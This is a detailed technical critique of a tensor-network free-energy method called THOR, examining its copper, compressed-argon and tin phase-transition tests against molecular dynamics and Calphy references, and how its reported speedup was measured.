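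$$\frac{E}{N} \approx u_0+\tfrac32 kT-3\,\frac{\Delta\ln L}{\Delta\beta}, \qquad P \approx -\frac{\Delta u_0}{\Delta v}+3kT\,\frac{\Delta \ln L}{\Delta v}$$

where u₀ and v are the energy of the motionless lattice and the volume, both per atom, and Δ stands for the difference between the two ends of the step.

If the step in volume is too large, the calculation gives the slope at the wrong volume. For copper, using the target volume and one 1% larger would give a result close to the pressure at a volume 0.5% too large. Kraus and colleagues' fit gives copper a bulk modulus (its resistance to compression) of about 128 GPa, so the calculated pressure would be about 0.64 GPa too low, the same drop that cooling the crystal by 90 K would cause. A step of 0.1% would reduce the error to 0.06 GPa. Using volumes 1% above and below the target, as Alexandrov and Petsev later did for their alloys, would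 reduce it to only about 0.02 GPa.

Energy is less sensitive to the step size. At 300 K, a one-sided step of 1% in β changes the vibrational part by about 0.2 millielectronvolts per atom. Taking the difference in β rather than in T helps because the lattice term in ln Z is exactly proportional to β, so its slope is correct for any step. The same 1% step in T would cause an error of about 35 millielectronvolts in the lattice energy, which is around -3.5 electronvolts per atom.

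Truong and colleagues checked their results by shrinking the steps until the results settled. This works because their Z contains no random noise. If Z came from random sampling, the noise would stay about the same size while the difference between the two values of Z shrank, so small steps would make the result worse. The check only removes the error from the finite step, so if the rank-1 formula gives the wrong slope, smaller steps will still converge on it.

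### What a run of four picoseconds can resolve

For the reference, Truong and colleagues ran MD on a block of 4 × 4 × 4 cubic cells, which holds 256 copper atoms, and scaled it to each density. Periodic boundaries make the block behave as part of an endless crystal. They held the volume fixed and used a Nosé-Hoover thermostat, which speeds up or slows the atoms so that their average kinetic energy matches the chosen temperature. Each run had 20,000 steps of 0.2 femtoseconds, or 4 picoseconds. They used the same protocol for argon.

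The run lasts only four picoseconds, but a crystal well below its melting point needs little time to sample its vibrations. The Debye temperature of 343.5 K that Kraus and colleagues use for copper implies that the fastest vibrations take about 0.14 picoseconds per cycle, so the run covers nearly 30 cycles. The slowest waves that fit in the block are shear waves with a period of roughly 0.6 picoseconds, so the run covers six or seven of their cycles. The time step is very small for copper, at about 700 steps per cycle of the fastest vibration, and the tin test used a step five times longer.

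We can estimate the random error by treating the crystal as a set of springs. At 300 K, the potential energy of 256 atoms fluctuates by about 2 millielectronvolts per atom, and the pressure by about 0.09 GPa. If snapshots 0.2 picoseconds apart are independent, the run contains 20 of them, and the averages have random errors of about 0.4 millielectronvolts per atom and 0.02 GPa. Any time spent letting the crystal settle reduces the number of useful snapshots. A run that starts from a perfect lattice has no vibrational potential energy at first, so including that early stretch would make the average energy too low.

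The simulation and the rank-1 formula also differ slightly but systematically, because the simulated block cannot drift as a whole and so has 765 vibrations, whereas the formula includes 768. At 300 K this difference amounts to 0.3 millielectronvolts per atom, about as much as the random error.

None of these errors would be visible on a graph that spans several gigapascals, so the runs are adequate for Truong and colleagues' comparison. They fall well short of the references in the later alloy study, where Alexandrov and Petsev compared pressures with simulations of 1,024 atoms, gave error bars of two standard deviations, and used 65,536 atoms for their main test.

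### The result

At all three densities, THOR's energies and pressures follow the MD curves at both rank 1 and rank 2. Truong and colleagues show the comparison in a graph but don't give a table of the differences.

The pressure curves are better evidence than the energy curves, but only their slopes test the method. Both calculations share the motionless lattice's contribution to the pressure, so the curves have to meet at low temperature. Only the thermal contribution can differ, and for copper at 300 K it is about 2 GPa. At the lowest density, it almost exactly cancels the lattice contribution, which is negative because the heated crystal is larger than the motionless lattice would be at zero pressure.

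A 10% error in the thermal part would shift the pressure by about 0.2 GPa at 300 K. This shift is ten times the estimated random error of the simulation, but it is easy to overlook on a graph covering all three densities. The MD runs were therefore precise enough for a much stricter test than the graph provides, and a table of differences would have shown how accurate rank 1 is.

There is still good reason to expect accurate pressures. In a face-centered cubic crystal where the only forces come from identical springs between nearest neighbors, the rank-1 free energy is about 0.25 kT per atom too high, or 6 millielectronvolts at 300 K. This figure comes from numerically averaging the logarithms of the crystal's vibrational stiffnesses. As with the row of atoms, the offset does not affect the pressure if compression only stiffens the springs. Copper is more complicated because its potential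 reaches beyond the nearest neighbors and includes the many-body term. But even if the offset changed by a tenth between the lowest and highest density, the average error in pressure over that range would be only 0.15 GPa at 300 K. The copper test could therefore succeed completely on energy and pressure even if the free energy, which the graph does not show, were off by several millielectronvolts per atom.

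The agreement between rank 1 and rank 2 may be much weaker evidence of convergence than such agreement usually is. If the mixed entries are negligible, rank 2 leaves the energy and pressure unchanged, so the two ranks would agree even if both had the same error.

Los Alamos National Laboratory describes the copper simulations as the validation of the method and says THOR matches "results from the best Los Alamos simulations" without loss of accuracy. The copper simulations followed 256 atoms for 4 picoseconds. They are suitable for a perfect crystal far from melting, but they are small and short, and the published graph includes no numerical measure of the accuracy.

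Measurements on real copper were available for most of this range. *Thermal Equation of State of Copper Studied by High P-T Synchrotron X-ray* reports copper's unit-cell volume at pressures up to 8.1 GPa and temperatures up to 1,100 K. Comparing THOR's results with these data would have tested the SMATB potential together with the integral. The comparison would have needed some care at low temperatures, because THOR and MD both treat atoms as classical particles. In the Debye model, copper's heat capacity at 300 K is about 6% below the classical value, and the gap widens as the metal cools.

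## Argon at about twice its normal density

Argon was the only one of the three materials that needed a rank higher than 1. Truong and colleagues followed the same procedure as for copper, with three fixed densities, a range of temperatures, and MD runs of 256 atoms for comparison. But they changed two things at once, compressing argon far more than copper and taking its energy from a neural network instead of a fitted formula.

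### How extreme the pressure was

Cold solid argon at low pressure has a density of about 1.77 g/cm³. The table gives estimates for real argon at the three test densities, based on measurements that Dewaele, Rosa and colleagues report in *Stability and equation of state of face-centered cubic and hexagonal close packed* (2021). They squeezed argon between diamonds, measured its volume with X-rays, and fitted the pressure of the cold crystal with

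$$P_0=3K_0\,(1-x^{1/3})\,x^{-2/3}\exp\!\left[\tfrac32(K_0'-1)(1-x^{1/3})\right],\qquad x=\frac{V}{V_0}$$

where V₀ = 38.0 Å³ per atom, K₀ = 2.65 GPa and K₀′ = 7.423. A thermal term adds about 0.6 GPa at 300 K.

| Density (g/cm³) | Relative to cold solid argon | Distance between neighbors (ångströms) | Estimated pressure at 300 K (GPa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.23 | 1.82 | 3.07 | 13.9 |
| 3.35 | 1.89 | 3.04 | 16.4 |
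| 3.48 | 1.97 | 3.00 | 19.3 |

The highest pressure in the argon test was only about twice the highest in the copper test, but uncompressed argon is nearly fifty times softer than copper. Argon lost almost half its volume, compared with 6% for copper, and its neighboring atoms moved about 20% closer together.

High-pressure laboratories routinely reach these pressures, so "extreme" somewhat overstates them. Los Alamos National Laboratory wrote only of "noble gases at high pressure". The pressures are 10 to 14 times the 1.4 GPa at which argon solidifies at room temperature, and similar to those in rock 400 to 550 kilometers underground. Laboratories often use argon just to transmit pressure to another sample. Dewaele and colleagues went to 114 GPa, and *Toroidal diamond anvil cell for detailed measurements under extreme static pressures* describes argon at 429 GPa.

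The face-centered cubic structure is a sound choice for these conditions. Dewaele and colleagues saw some argon change to hexagonal close packing, starting between about 4 and 13 GPa depending on the sample, but the hexagonal phase made up only about 4% of the crystal even at 61 GPa.

Compression also makes argon's vibrations much faster. It raises the Debye temperature from 93 K to between 350 and 395 K, according to Dewaele and colleagues' formula. That is slightly above copper's, so the four-picosecond MD runs cover about as many vibrations as they did for copper. Estimated as before, the random errors at 300 K are about 0.4 millielectronvolts per atom in the energy and 0.01 GPa in the pressure, so a gap visible on the published graph is too large to be noise.

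### The neural network

HIP-NN stands for Hierarchically Interacting Particle Neural Network. Chigaev, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Lightweight and Effective Tensor Sensitivity for Atomistic Neural Networks*, describe how it works. The network gives every atom a list of numbers, called features, which at first record only the chemical element. An interaction layer then updates each list using the lists of the atom's neighbors:

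$$z'_{i,a}=f\Big(\sum_{j,b}v_{ab}(r_{ij})\,z_{j,b}+\sum_b W_{ab}\,z_{i,b}+B_a\Big)$$

Here z_{i,a} is feature a of atom i, r_ij is the distance to neighbor j, and f is a fixed nonlinear function. Training determines the distance functions v and the constants W and B. Further layers process each atom's features separately. The network computes an energy contribution for each atom at the start and after each group of layers. The potential energy U is the sum of all these contributions.

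The argon network has 60 features per atom and two interaction layers. In pure argon all atoms start with identical features, so the first interaction layer gives each atom information about the distances to its neighbors. The second adds information about the neighbors' surroundings. Atoms more than 5.5 ångströms apart do not interact directly, but the second layer lets an atom's energy depend on others up to 11 ångströms away.

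Like the copper potential, the first layer sums functions of distance over the neighbors and then applies a nonlinear function, which for copper is a square root. The nonlinear function makes both potentials many-body. The original HIP-NN uses only distances. Chigaev and colleagues added information about directions, which increased the number of trainable parameters by less than 1%. Truong and colleagues cite both versions.

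### Training on clusters of up to 40 atoms

The training data came from MP2, a quantum-chemical method. It starts from a calculation in which each electron feels only the average effect of the others, and adds the lowest-order correction for how electrons avoid each other. Truong and colleagues used active learning to choose the arrangements of atoms to calculate:

1. They trained eight networks on the data they had.
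2. They ran MD on clusters of up to 40 argon atoms, with a weak inward force on any atom more than 7 ångströms from the center.
3. When the standard deviation of the eight force predictions exceeded 0.25 electronvolts per ångström, they stopped the run. Disagreement of this kind marks arrangements that the data do not yet cover, and new MP2 calculations fill the gap.

Twenty rounds produced 425 calculations. The final network was trained on 80% of them and validated on another 10%. The errors tabulated in the paper were measured on the last 10%, only 42 or 43 clusters, so they apply to clusters like those in the training set, not to a dense crystal.

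Geometry suggests that the dense crystal lies outside the training data. At the test densities, each atom has 42 neighbors within 5.5 ångströms. An atom in a 40-atom cluster can have at most 39, and most have far fewer because they sit near the surface. Density is a bigger problem, because forty atoms spread through a sphere of radius 7 ångströms have 36 Å³ each, close to the volume in uncompressed solid argon, whereas the test crystals allow 19 to 21 Å³. The inward force of 0.01 electronvolts per ångström on each atom outside the sphere corresponds to a pressure of roughly 0.1 GPa. Hot atoms in a cluster can come within 3 ångströms of each other when they collide, but an atom is very unlikely to have twelve neighbors that close at once.

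The threshold for disagreement was also loose for this purpose. In the crystal at 300 K, the typical thermal force on an atom along one axis is about 0.4 electronvolts per ångström, estimated with the Lennard-Jones potential, a simple formula for the interaction between two argon atoms. The eight networks' predictions could disagree by more than half that amount without triggering a new calculation.

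Other work with HIP-NN covered dense matter more directly. *Machine learning potentials with Iterative Boltzmann Inversion* (2023) trained a network for aluminum on about 6,000 calculations in periodic boxes of 55 to 250 atoms. *Stoichiometry Dependent Properties of Cerium Hydride* (2026) also used eight networks, for cerium and its hydrides, but started from crystals with lattice parameters 0.5 to 2.5 times the normal value.

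One argument for using clusters is that the energy of a rare gas, as Dewaele and colleagues point out, is well approximated by contributions from pairs of atoms plus rapidly shrinking corrections from larger groups. A 40-atom cluster contains 780 pairs and 9,880 triples, so even a few hundred clusters hold a lot of information about both. But a HIP-NN is not built as a sum over pairs and triples, and accurate energies for loose clusters do not guarantee sensible ones for an atom with 42 close neighbors. One check that needs little computation is to compare the energy contributions from the network's successive stages. *Neural Network Potentials* (2021) explains that these should shrink from one stage to the next and that their sizes can help estimate the uncertainty, so an unusually large last contribution in the dense crystal would be a warning sign.

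The comparison with MD is still fair, since both calculations use the same network. But a network used outside the range of its training data can produce artificial bumps and couplings in the energy, which could make the integral harder to compute than it would be for real argon.

### Rank 1 misses and rank 2 comes closer

At all three densities, the rank-1 energies and pressures differ visibly from the MD results, and the rank-2 values are closer. Truong and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent. As with copper, they show a graph but no table of differences. They do not report a rank-3 calculation, which would have indicated whether the results were converging, or the value of δ, the shift between the two pivots, on which the rank-2 result depends.

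The pressure gap is more serious than it looks. By Dewaele and colleagues' formula for the Grüneisen parameter, classical vibrations in argon at these densities contribute only about 1 GPa at 300 K. The remaining 13 GPa or more comes from the motionless lattice, which both methods calculate from the same potential. If the network's pressures resemble the measured ones, a gap of 0.2 GPa would be about 1% of the total pressure but about 20% of the vibrational part, which is the part THOR has to integrate.

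The energy gap is more surprising because rank 1 gives the exact energy of coupled springs, as in the two-spring example, so a second pivot would have no energy error to correct in a crystal of perfect springs. The argon gap must therefore come from departures from perfect springs or from a numerical fault.

### The non-pairwise explanation

Truong and colleagues attribute the need for rank 2 to the network's "non-pairwise" energy, which is not a sum over pairs of atoms. They write that they used the model mainly to show that such energies require higher-order tensor integration, so that was apparently the purpose of the argon test.

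The forces between argon atoms are not purely pairwise. In Maltby, Robles-Navarro and colleagues (2026), *Pressure-Dependent hcp-to-fcc Phase Transition Path Derived from Exact Lattice Summations*, the main long-range three-body term lowers the crystal's calculated binding energy from 95 to 88 millielectronvolts per atom, and many-body forces become more important under compression. The network cannot have learned this term, which first appears one order beyond MP2, but MP2 includes other three-body effects at short range. *Quasi Harmonic Lattice Dynamics and Molecular Dynamics calculations for the Lennard-Jones solids* concludes that a standard version of the Lennard-Jones potential is unusable for argon beyond 2 GPa. A many-body model was therefore a reasonable choice for argon at 14 to 19 GPa.

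Pair forces already couple the coordinates, and even the two-spring example, which has only pair forces, cannot be represented exactly at any finite rank. Non-pairwise forces therefore do not necessarily imply a higher rank.

Copper and tin are stronger evidence against the explanation, because their potentials are both many-body and rank 1 was enough for them. Elastic constants give one measure of how far a crystal's forces are from pairwise. As *A simple environment-dependent overlap potential and Cauchy violation in solid argon* explains, if only pairs of atoms interact in a cubic crystal like argon, two of the constants must satisfy C₁₂ - C₄₄ = 2P at pressure P. Dense argon violates this rule, but so does ordinary copper. At zero pressure, copper's two constants should be equal, but they are about 122 and 75 GPa, a difference of more than a third of its bulk modulus. Strong non-pairwise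 forces therefore do not by themselves make rank 1 insufficient.

### Compression, anharmonicity or the network

Compression alone is an unlikely cause. If neighboring atoms repel each other with an energy proportional to an inverse power of their distance, compression multiplies every stiffness in the crystal by the same factor, so the rank-1 pressure is exact, as it is for the row of springs. In a Lennard-Jones crystal, the stiffnesses do not all change by exactly the same factor, but the resulting pressure error is only about 0.01 GPa at 300 K, according to a rough nearest-neighbor estimate.

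The copper test by Ning and colleagues reached a similar compression. They used a many-body potential of the same type as THOR's and reduced the volume by nearly half, from 11.85 to 6.07 Å³ per atom. Up to 1,000 K, the energies agreed with MD to within 0.09%. The 2% agreement in pressure is a weaker check, because at hundreds of gigapascals 2% can exceed the entire thermal pressure at room temperature.

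When they repeated the room-temperature test with a Lennard-Jones potential, down to 7.54 Å³ per atom, the difference in pressure fell to about 0.1%. They attribute the larger differences in the first test to MD, where many-body pressures are harder to average. That may be right, since those pressures fluctuated by about 10%, compared with 0.03% for the pair potential. But the same numbers are also consistent with Truong and colleagues' view that rank 1 works better for pairwise energies, and the published comparison is not enough to determine which explanation is correct.

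Anharmonicity could explain the energy gap, since it is the one physical effect that makes the rank-1 energy wrong. But it should be small here, because compression makes argon behave more like a set of springs. In the Lennard-Jones study, MD and a spring-based theory differed noticeably only at very low pressure, and the difference tended to vanish as the pressure rose. Dewaele and colleagues also fitted their measurements well with a spring-based model.

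A direct estimate supports the same conclusion. It uses the lowest test density and the Lennard-Jones potential, with the well depth and bond length that Maltby and colleagues use for two argon atoms. At 300 K, an atom moving among fixed nearest neighbors is typically displaced by 0.06 ångströms along each axis. Anharmonic forces, which depart from those of a perfect spring, change its average energy by only about 0.3 millielectronvolts. The effect grows as the square of the temperature and reaches 3 or 4 millielectronvolts at 1,000 K. Rank 1 also omits anharmonic terms that couple different coordinates, which are probably of similar size. The energies at neighboring test densities should differ by about 70 to 80 millielectronvolts per atom, so an error of this kind would be almost invisible on the graph at room temperature, though perhaps not at much higher temperatures.

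The network is therefore the most likely cause, although the evidence is indirect. It was probably extrapolating beyond its training data, where nothing keeps the energy smooth or nearly harmonic. Its cutoff may also cause errors, because 24 of the 42 neighbors within range are 5.2 to 5.3 ångströms away, just inside the distance at which the interaction switches off. Small displacements or changes of volume could then produce forces that real argon does not have.

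### Experiments that would separate the causes

The first check requires only the data behind the published graph. If anharmonicity is responsible, the energy gap between rank 1 and MD should shrink as the square of the temperature. The pressure gap may also contain a part proportional to the temperature, from coupled springs. If the energy gap persists as the temperature approaches zero, the error is numerical, because at zero temperature both methods must give the energy of the motionless lattice.

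The next step would be to change the potential while keeping the densities, temperatures and MD protocol fixed. Maltby and colleagues provide a suitable pair formula for argon and a three-body term to add to it. HIP-NN could also be trained on energies computed with the pair formula, which would give a neural network with a purely pairwise target.

| Potential | Non-pairwise energy | Neural network |
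|---|---|---|
| Pair formula | No | No |
| Pair formula with three-body term | Yes | No |
| HIP-NN trained on the pair formula | Only through fitting errors | Yes |
| HIP-NN trained on MP2, as in the published test | Yes | Yes |

If rank 1 fails for all four potentials, the compressed crystal itself is the cause. If it fails only for the second and fourth, Truong and colleagues are right about non-pairwise forces. If it fails only for the third and fourth, the problem is probably in the network, and retraining it on compressed periodic crystals would show whether the training data or the network's form is responsible. If the data are responsible, rank 1 should be enough for argon too after retraining.

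## The transition between gray and white tin

The copper and argon tests compared energies and pressures, which can be right even when the free energy is wrong. The tin test does depend on the free energy, but only on its difference between two phases, so an error common to both would not show up.

### Two crystals of one element

Below about 13 °C, the stable form of tin is gray tin (α), a semiconductor with the crystal structure of diamond, in which each atom has four close neighbors. Above that temperature it is white tin (β), the familiar metal. Its crystal is tetragonal, and each atom has six neighbors at nearly the same distance. CALCE, a center for electronics reliability at the University of Maryland, gives densities of 5.77 g/cm³ for gray tin and 7.31 g/cm³ for white tin. White tin therefore swells by about 27% when it turns gray and can crumble, a problem engineers call tin pest.

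Tin changes between its gray and white forms so slowly that the equilibrium temperature is hard to measure. *Tin (Sn) at high pressure* (Deffrennes, Faure and colleagues, 2022) lists published values from 283 to 326 K. The highest came from an experiment that heated the sample by 10 K per minute, faster than the crystal could transform. The most careful measurements held the temperature steady for hours, and even then a few parts per million of impurities affected the result. Deffrennes and colleagues adopt 285 ± 2 K, and most simulation papers use 286 K.

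At absolute zero, gray tin is only about 20 millielectronvolts per atom lower in energy than white tin, according to *Understanding the difference in cohesive energies between alpha and beta tin* (2016). This difference is less than kT at room temperature, so the softer vibrations of white tin are enough to make it the stable phase on heating.

### How pressure and errors move the boundary

At the boundary, the two Gibbs free energies are equal. Heating lowers each of them in proportion to the phase's entropy S, and compression raises each in proportion to its volume V. They stay equal only along a line with the slope

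$$\frac{dT}{dP}=\frac{V_\beta-V_\alpha}{S_\beta-S_\alpha}$$

Deffrennes and colleagues cite an assessed value of 2.101 kilojoules per mole, or 21.8 millielectronvolts per atom, for the heat absorbed in the transition. Dividing this by the transition temperature of 286 K gives an entropy difference of 0.076 millielectronvolts per kelvin per atom. The densities imply that an atom takes up 7.2 Å³ less in white tin than in gray, so each gigapascal favors white tin by 45 millielectronvolts per atom and lowers the transition temperature by about 590 K. An older experiment in the same review covered 273 to 304 K at pressures up to 0.07 GPa and suggests a drop of roughly 450 K per gigapascal. At either rate, white tin becomes the stable form at almost any temperature once the pressure reaches somewhere above half a gigapascal.

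The entropy difference also determines how far the calculated transition temperature shifts when the difference between the two free energies is wrong. An error of 1 millielectronvolt per atom shifts it by 1/0.076, or about 13 K. The slope of 450 K per gigapascal would imply a larger entropy difference and a shift of 10 K. One millielectronvolt is only about 0.03% of the energy that binds an atom in the crystal.

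### The potential

Truong and colleagues used a MEAM potential from *Atomistic Simulations of Pure Tin* (Ko, Kim and colleagues, 2018). In this potential, the electron density that neighbors create at an atom's position depends on their directions, so a single formula can describe both the four directed bonds of gray tin and the metallic bonding of white tin.

Ko and colleagues adjusted 14 parameters to match energies and forces from density functional theory (DFT), a quantum-mechanical method, for 63 arrangements of atoms. Weighting the two phases equally made the potential worse overall, so they gave more weight to white tin. In their potential, white tin's lattice is at an energy minimum, which THOR needs for its pivot. The lattice was not at a minimum in the earlier MEAM potentials they tested, because some small displacements lowered its energy.

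The potential is less accurate for the transition itself. Its typical energy error across the atomic arrangements used to fit it is 44 millielectronvolts per atom, larger than the model's energy difference of 33 millielectronvolts per atom between the two phases. Truong and colleagues write that the potential is "known to accurately model" the transition temperature, but Ko and colleagues calculated 460 K using the quasi-harmonic approximation, which treats the crystal at each volume as a set of coupled springs. They suggested that this approximation caused the discrepancy.

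Later work supports that explanation. Šesták, Mrovec and Friák (2026), in *Accurate Prediction of the α→β Phase Transformation Temperature in Tin*, trained a machine-learned potential on DFT data and used it to calculate the transition temperature in two ways. The quasi-harmonic approximation gave 377 K, and thermodynamic integration gave 288 K.

| Calculation | Energy of white tin above gray at 0 K (millielectronvolts per atom) | Transition at ordinary pressure (K) |
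|---|---|---|
| DFT by Ko and colleagues, quasi-harmonic | 41 | 470 |
| MEAM potential of Ko and colleagues, quasi-harmonic | 33 | 460 |
| Potential of Šesták and colleagues, quasi-harmonic | 38 | 377 |
| Potential of Šesták and colleagues, thermodynamic integration | 38 | 288 |
| Experiment | About 20 (estimate) | 286 |

Šesták and colleagues caution that their close match with experiment may be partly due to canceling errors, because different versions of DFT give widely different values for the energy gap. This does not affect the THOR test, because both sides of that comparison used the same potential.

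### The reference calculation

The reference came from Calphy, an open-source program Menon and colleagues wrote to automate free-energy calculations. For each phase, Calphy first runs a short simulation to find the equilibrium volume and how far the atoms move from their sites. It uses those distances to set the stiffness of the springs in an Einstein crystal, then switches between that crystal and the real one to obtain the free energy at a starting temperature T₀.

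A temperature sweep extends the result to other temperatures. The Boltzmann factor depends only on the ratio U/kT, so multiplying the energy by λ = T₀/T has the same effect on the arrangements of atoms as heating the crystal from T₀ to T. Calphy keeps the simulated temperature at T₀ and gradually changes λ, scaling the pressure by the same factor. The Gibbs free energy at T is then

$$G(T)=\frac{T}{T_0}\left[G(T_0)+\int_1^{T_0/T}\langle U+PV\rangle_\lambda\,d\lambda\right]-\frac32NkT\ln\frac{T}{T_0}$$

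where the last term accounts for the atoms' motion. One sweep, run forward and then back, gives G at every temperature in the range. In a test on titanium, Menon and colleagues found a transition between two crystal structures at 1,150 K. Direct simulation had also given 1,150 K, and a separate Monte Carlo method 1,152 K.

Truong and colleagues ran Calphy for both phases at 41 pressures, every 0.05 GPa from 0 to 2 GPa, sweeping the temperature from 100 to 600 K. Each calculation had 10,000 steps (10 picoseconds) of equilibration, followed by a sweep of 50,000 steps (50 picoseconds). They took the transition temperature at each pressure to be where the two phases' free-energy curves crossed.

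These sweeps are fast, at 10 K per picosecond. *A thermodynamic correction layer for machine learning interatomic potentials* (2026), which also uses Calphy, takes 50 picoseconds for every 150 K, or 3 K per picosecond. Menon and colleagues reached a precision of 0.1 millielectronvolts in 50 picoseconds, but they were switching iron to an Einstein crystal at a single temperature, so the same precision cannot be assumed for a 500 K sweep in tin. Truong and colleagues do not report the number of atoms or a repeat with slower sweeps, either of which would help readers judge the uncertainty.

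Ko and colleagues' tabulated properties also suggest that much of the chosen pressure range contains no boundary between gray and white tin. In their model, an atom takes up 8.1 Å³ less in white tin than in gray, so about 0.65 GPa offsets the energy gap of 33 millielectronvolts. Above that pressure, white tin should be stable at every temperature. If the boundary is roughly straight, only about ten of the 41 pressures should have a transition between 100 and 600 K.

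Melting also complicates the calculation, because white tin melts at 368 K in this model, compared with 505 K in reality, and the sweeps continued far above 368 K. A perfect crystal can stay solid somewhat above its melting point in a short simulation because it has no surface or defect where liquid can start to form. If it melted partway through a sweep, the forward and backward sweeps would no longer match, and the free-energy curve would be wrong from that point on. The quasi-harmonic transition temperature, 460 K, is also above the model's melting point. Thermodynamic integration may give a lower temperature, as it did for Šesták and colleagues, but near zero pressure part of the calculated boundary could still lie where the liquid is more stable than either crystal.

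### The THOR calculation

THOR also began with MD, which Truong and colleagues used to create the starting structure of each phase at a given pressure. White tin needs this more than copper does, because its shape can change as well as its volume. They then computed the configurational integral at rank 1, obtained the pressure from it, and evaluated

$$\frac{G}{N}=\frac{-kT\ln Z+PV}{N}$$

for both phases on a grid of temperatures and pressures. This expression leaves out the contribution from the atoms' motion, which is the same for both phases at a given temperature and cancels in the comparison.

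The rank-1 formula shows what determines the crossing. With a single length L for gray tin, L_x and L_z for white tin, and u and v for the energy of the motionless lattice and the volume per atom, the difference is

$$\frac{G_\alpha-G_\beta}{N}=(u_\alpha-u_\beta)+P(v_\alpha-v_\beta)+kT\ln\frac{L_x^2L_z}{L^3}$$

At low temperature and pressure, the first term dominates and gray tin is stable. White tin becomes stable when the extra room its atoms have to move outweighs its higher energy. If the atoms are treated as though held in place by springs, an entropy difference of 0.076 millielectronvolts per kelvin corresponds to a ratio of about 2.4 inside the logarithm. A 4% error in that ratio would shift the transition temperature by about 13 K.

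The PV term can also introduce error. At a fixed volume, an error of 0.01 GPa in the computed pressure of white tin changes PV by 1.7 millielectronvolts per atom. This does not affect the phase boundary if the resulting free energy is plotted at the computed pressure. If it is plotted at the intended pressure instead, and gray tin has no similar error, the boundary moves by about 22 K. Truong and colleagues do not say which pressure they used.

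### Close agreement on a 25 K grid

Truong and colleagues plot the two boundaries together and describe the agreement as close, with rank 1 sufficient for tin. The speedup figure also comes from this test, in which THOR took about 5 core-hours and the simulations took 2,560 (a core-hour is one processor core working for one hour).

The comparison is coarse because Truong and colleagues fitted the Calphy transition temperatures to a grid with 25 K spacing and ran THOR on the same grid. If both results are rounded to the nearest grid point, transition temperatures almost 25 K apart can end up at the same point, and nearly equal ones can end up at neighboring points. A shift of 25 K corresponds to an error of 1.9 millielectronvolts per atom in the free-energy difference, so the error could be nearly that large even if the results agreed perfectly on the graph.

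One pressure step of 0.05 GPa moves the boundary of real tin by about 30 K, slightly more than one temperature step. The graph is therefore good evidence that THOR finds the right region and slope, but it is too coarse to show whether THOR reaches the accuracy of a millielectronvolt or better that free-energy methods often aim for.

A finer comparison would have needed little extra work. THOR's results are free of noise, so interpolating between grid points would locate the crossing to within a few kelvin. Calphy's sweeps already cover the temperatures in between.

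### Why the rank-1 errors have to match

In the face-centered cubic example, the rank-1 free energy was about 6 millielectronvolts per atom too high at 300 K. The same error in only one of the tin phases would move the phase boundary by nearly 80 K. The boundary will be within half a grid step of the right temperature only if the errors in gray and white tin differ by no more than about 1 millielectronvolt per atom.

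The two crystals differ enough that their errors are not guaranteed to cancel. Suppose, as an illustration not taken from the papers, that identical springs join each atom to its nearest neighbors and resist displacement equally in every direction. The rank-1 free energy would then be 0.27 kT per atom too high for gray tin, which has four neighbors, and 0.17 kT too high for white tin, which has six. Most of the error cancels, but the remaining 0.10 kT, or 2.3 millielectronvolts at 286 K, would make gray tin appear less stable than it is and lower the calculated transition temperature by about 30 K. Real bonds resist stretching more than bending, which generally makes both excesses larger.

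The MEAM potential may add to the problem because it makes both crystals too easy to shear. Ko and colleagues report that it gives C₄₄, one of the elastic constants that measure resistance to shear, as 10.5 GPa in gray tin, against a measured 42.6, and 7.9 GPa in white tin, against 22. Low resistance to shear leads to soft vibrations in which large regions move together, and rank 1 handles these poorly.

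Šesták and colleagues found that anharmonic effects lower the free energy of white tin by about 11 millielectronvolts per atom at 300 K, but that of gray tin by only about 2. This difference accounts for the drop in their calculated transition temperature from 377 to 288 K, or about 10 K per millielectronvolt, in line with the estimate from measured entropies. The forces in their simulations typically differed from those that perfect springs would produce by 58% of the total force in white tin and 24% in gray tin.

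Rank 1 includes the anharmonicity of an atom moving alone along one axis but omits the part that involves several coordinates at once. The quasi-harmonic approximation, by contrast, includes the coupling between springs but neglects the remaining anharmonicity. It is unknown how much of the 9-millielectronvolt difference rank 1 would recover, and that amount could be quite different for the MEAM potential.

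Truong and colleagues compare only the crossings, so their test doesn't show how large the excess is in either phase or how well the two cancel. They could check both with data they already have, by adding the contribution from the atoms' motion to THOR's values and comparing the results with the absolute free energy that Calphy produces for each phase. Calculating the stiffness matrices with the same potential would then show how much of any excess comes from the coupling between springs. In the spring model, the excess grows in proportion to temperature, so a mismatch would be clearest near zero pressure, where the transition temperature is highest.

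### Phases and processes outside the test

The test covers only a small part of tin's phase diagram. According to Deffrennes and colleagues, white tin at room temperature changes into another tetragonal structure at about 10 GPa, five times the highest pressure in the test. Body-centered cubic tin appears at around 40 GPa and a hexagonal phase at 157 GPa. Between 30 and 50 GPa, calculations show that the crystal can distort from one body-centered shape to another with almost no change in energy. That would be hard for the rank-1 formula to handle, because it relies on a sharp peak around a single structure.

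In *Modeling the High-Pressure Solid and Liquid Phases of Tin from Deep Potentials* (2022), Chen, Yuan and colleagues simulated much more of the phase diagram. They trained a machine-learned potential for pressures up to 50 GPa and temperatures up to 2,000 K. They then used thermodynamic integration to find the free energies of gray tin, white tin, the next tetragonal phase and the liquid, as well as a point where three phases coexist. THOR's formula cannot handle the liquid, because liquid atoms have no fixed sites to center the grid on. The 2026 method of Alexandrov and Petsev also excludes melting and phase transitions in general.

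Comparing two phases also cannot reveal a third that is more stable than both. *The Tin Pest Problem as a Test of Density Functionals* (2020), for example, found a transition from gray to white tin at 400 K, but it also found that a simple hexagonal structure always had a lower free energy than white tin and became more stable than gray tin at 370 K. In the MEAM potential, three other simple structures lie only 17 to 20 millielectronvolts per atom above white tin at absolute zero. Truong and colleagues did not calculate the free energies of these three structures.

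The two phases' free energies also don't determine how fast one turns into the other, because that depends on how a region of the new phase forms and grows inside the old one, and on the energy barriers along the way. The rank-1 calculation treats each phase as a perfect crystal and doesn't sample the arrangements in between, so it could not predict how long a piece of white tin would last in the cold.

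## How the 400-fold speedup was measured

The tin phase diagram is the only calculation for which Truong and colleagues report computing time. THOR needed about 5 core-hours and the MD simulations needed 2,560, a ratio of 512. If "about 5" means 4.5 to 5.5, the ratio is between 465 and 569. The phrase "more than 400 times faster" in the Los Alamos National Laboratory press release is probably a cautious rounding of this ratio, since it would be correct for any THOR computing time below 6.4 core-hours. The abstract of the journal version doesn't include a ratio.

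ScienceDaily's version of the story applied the speedup to all three materials with the words "in each case". But Truong and colleagues give no timings for copper or argon, and the copper simulations cannot have taken thousands of hours. Each copper run followed 256 atoms for 20,000 steps, which one processor core can probably finish in about a minute with a formula as simple as SMATB.

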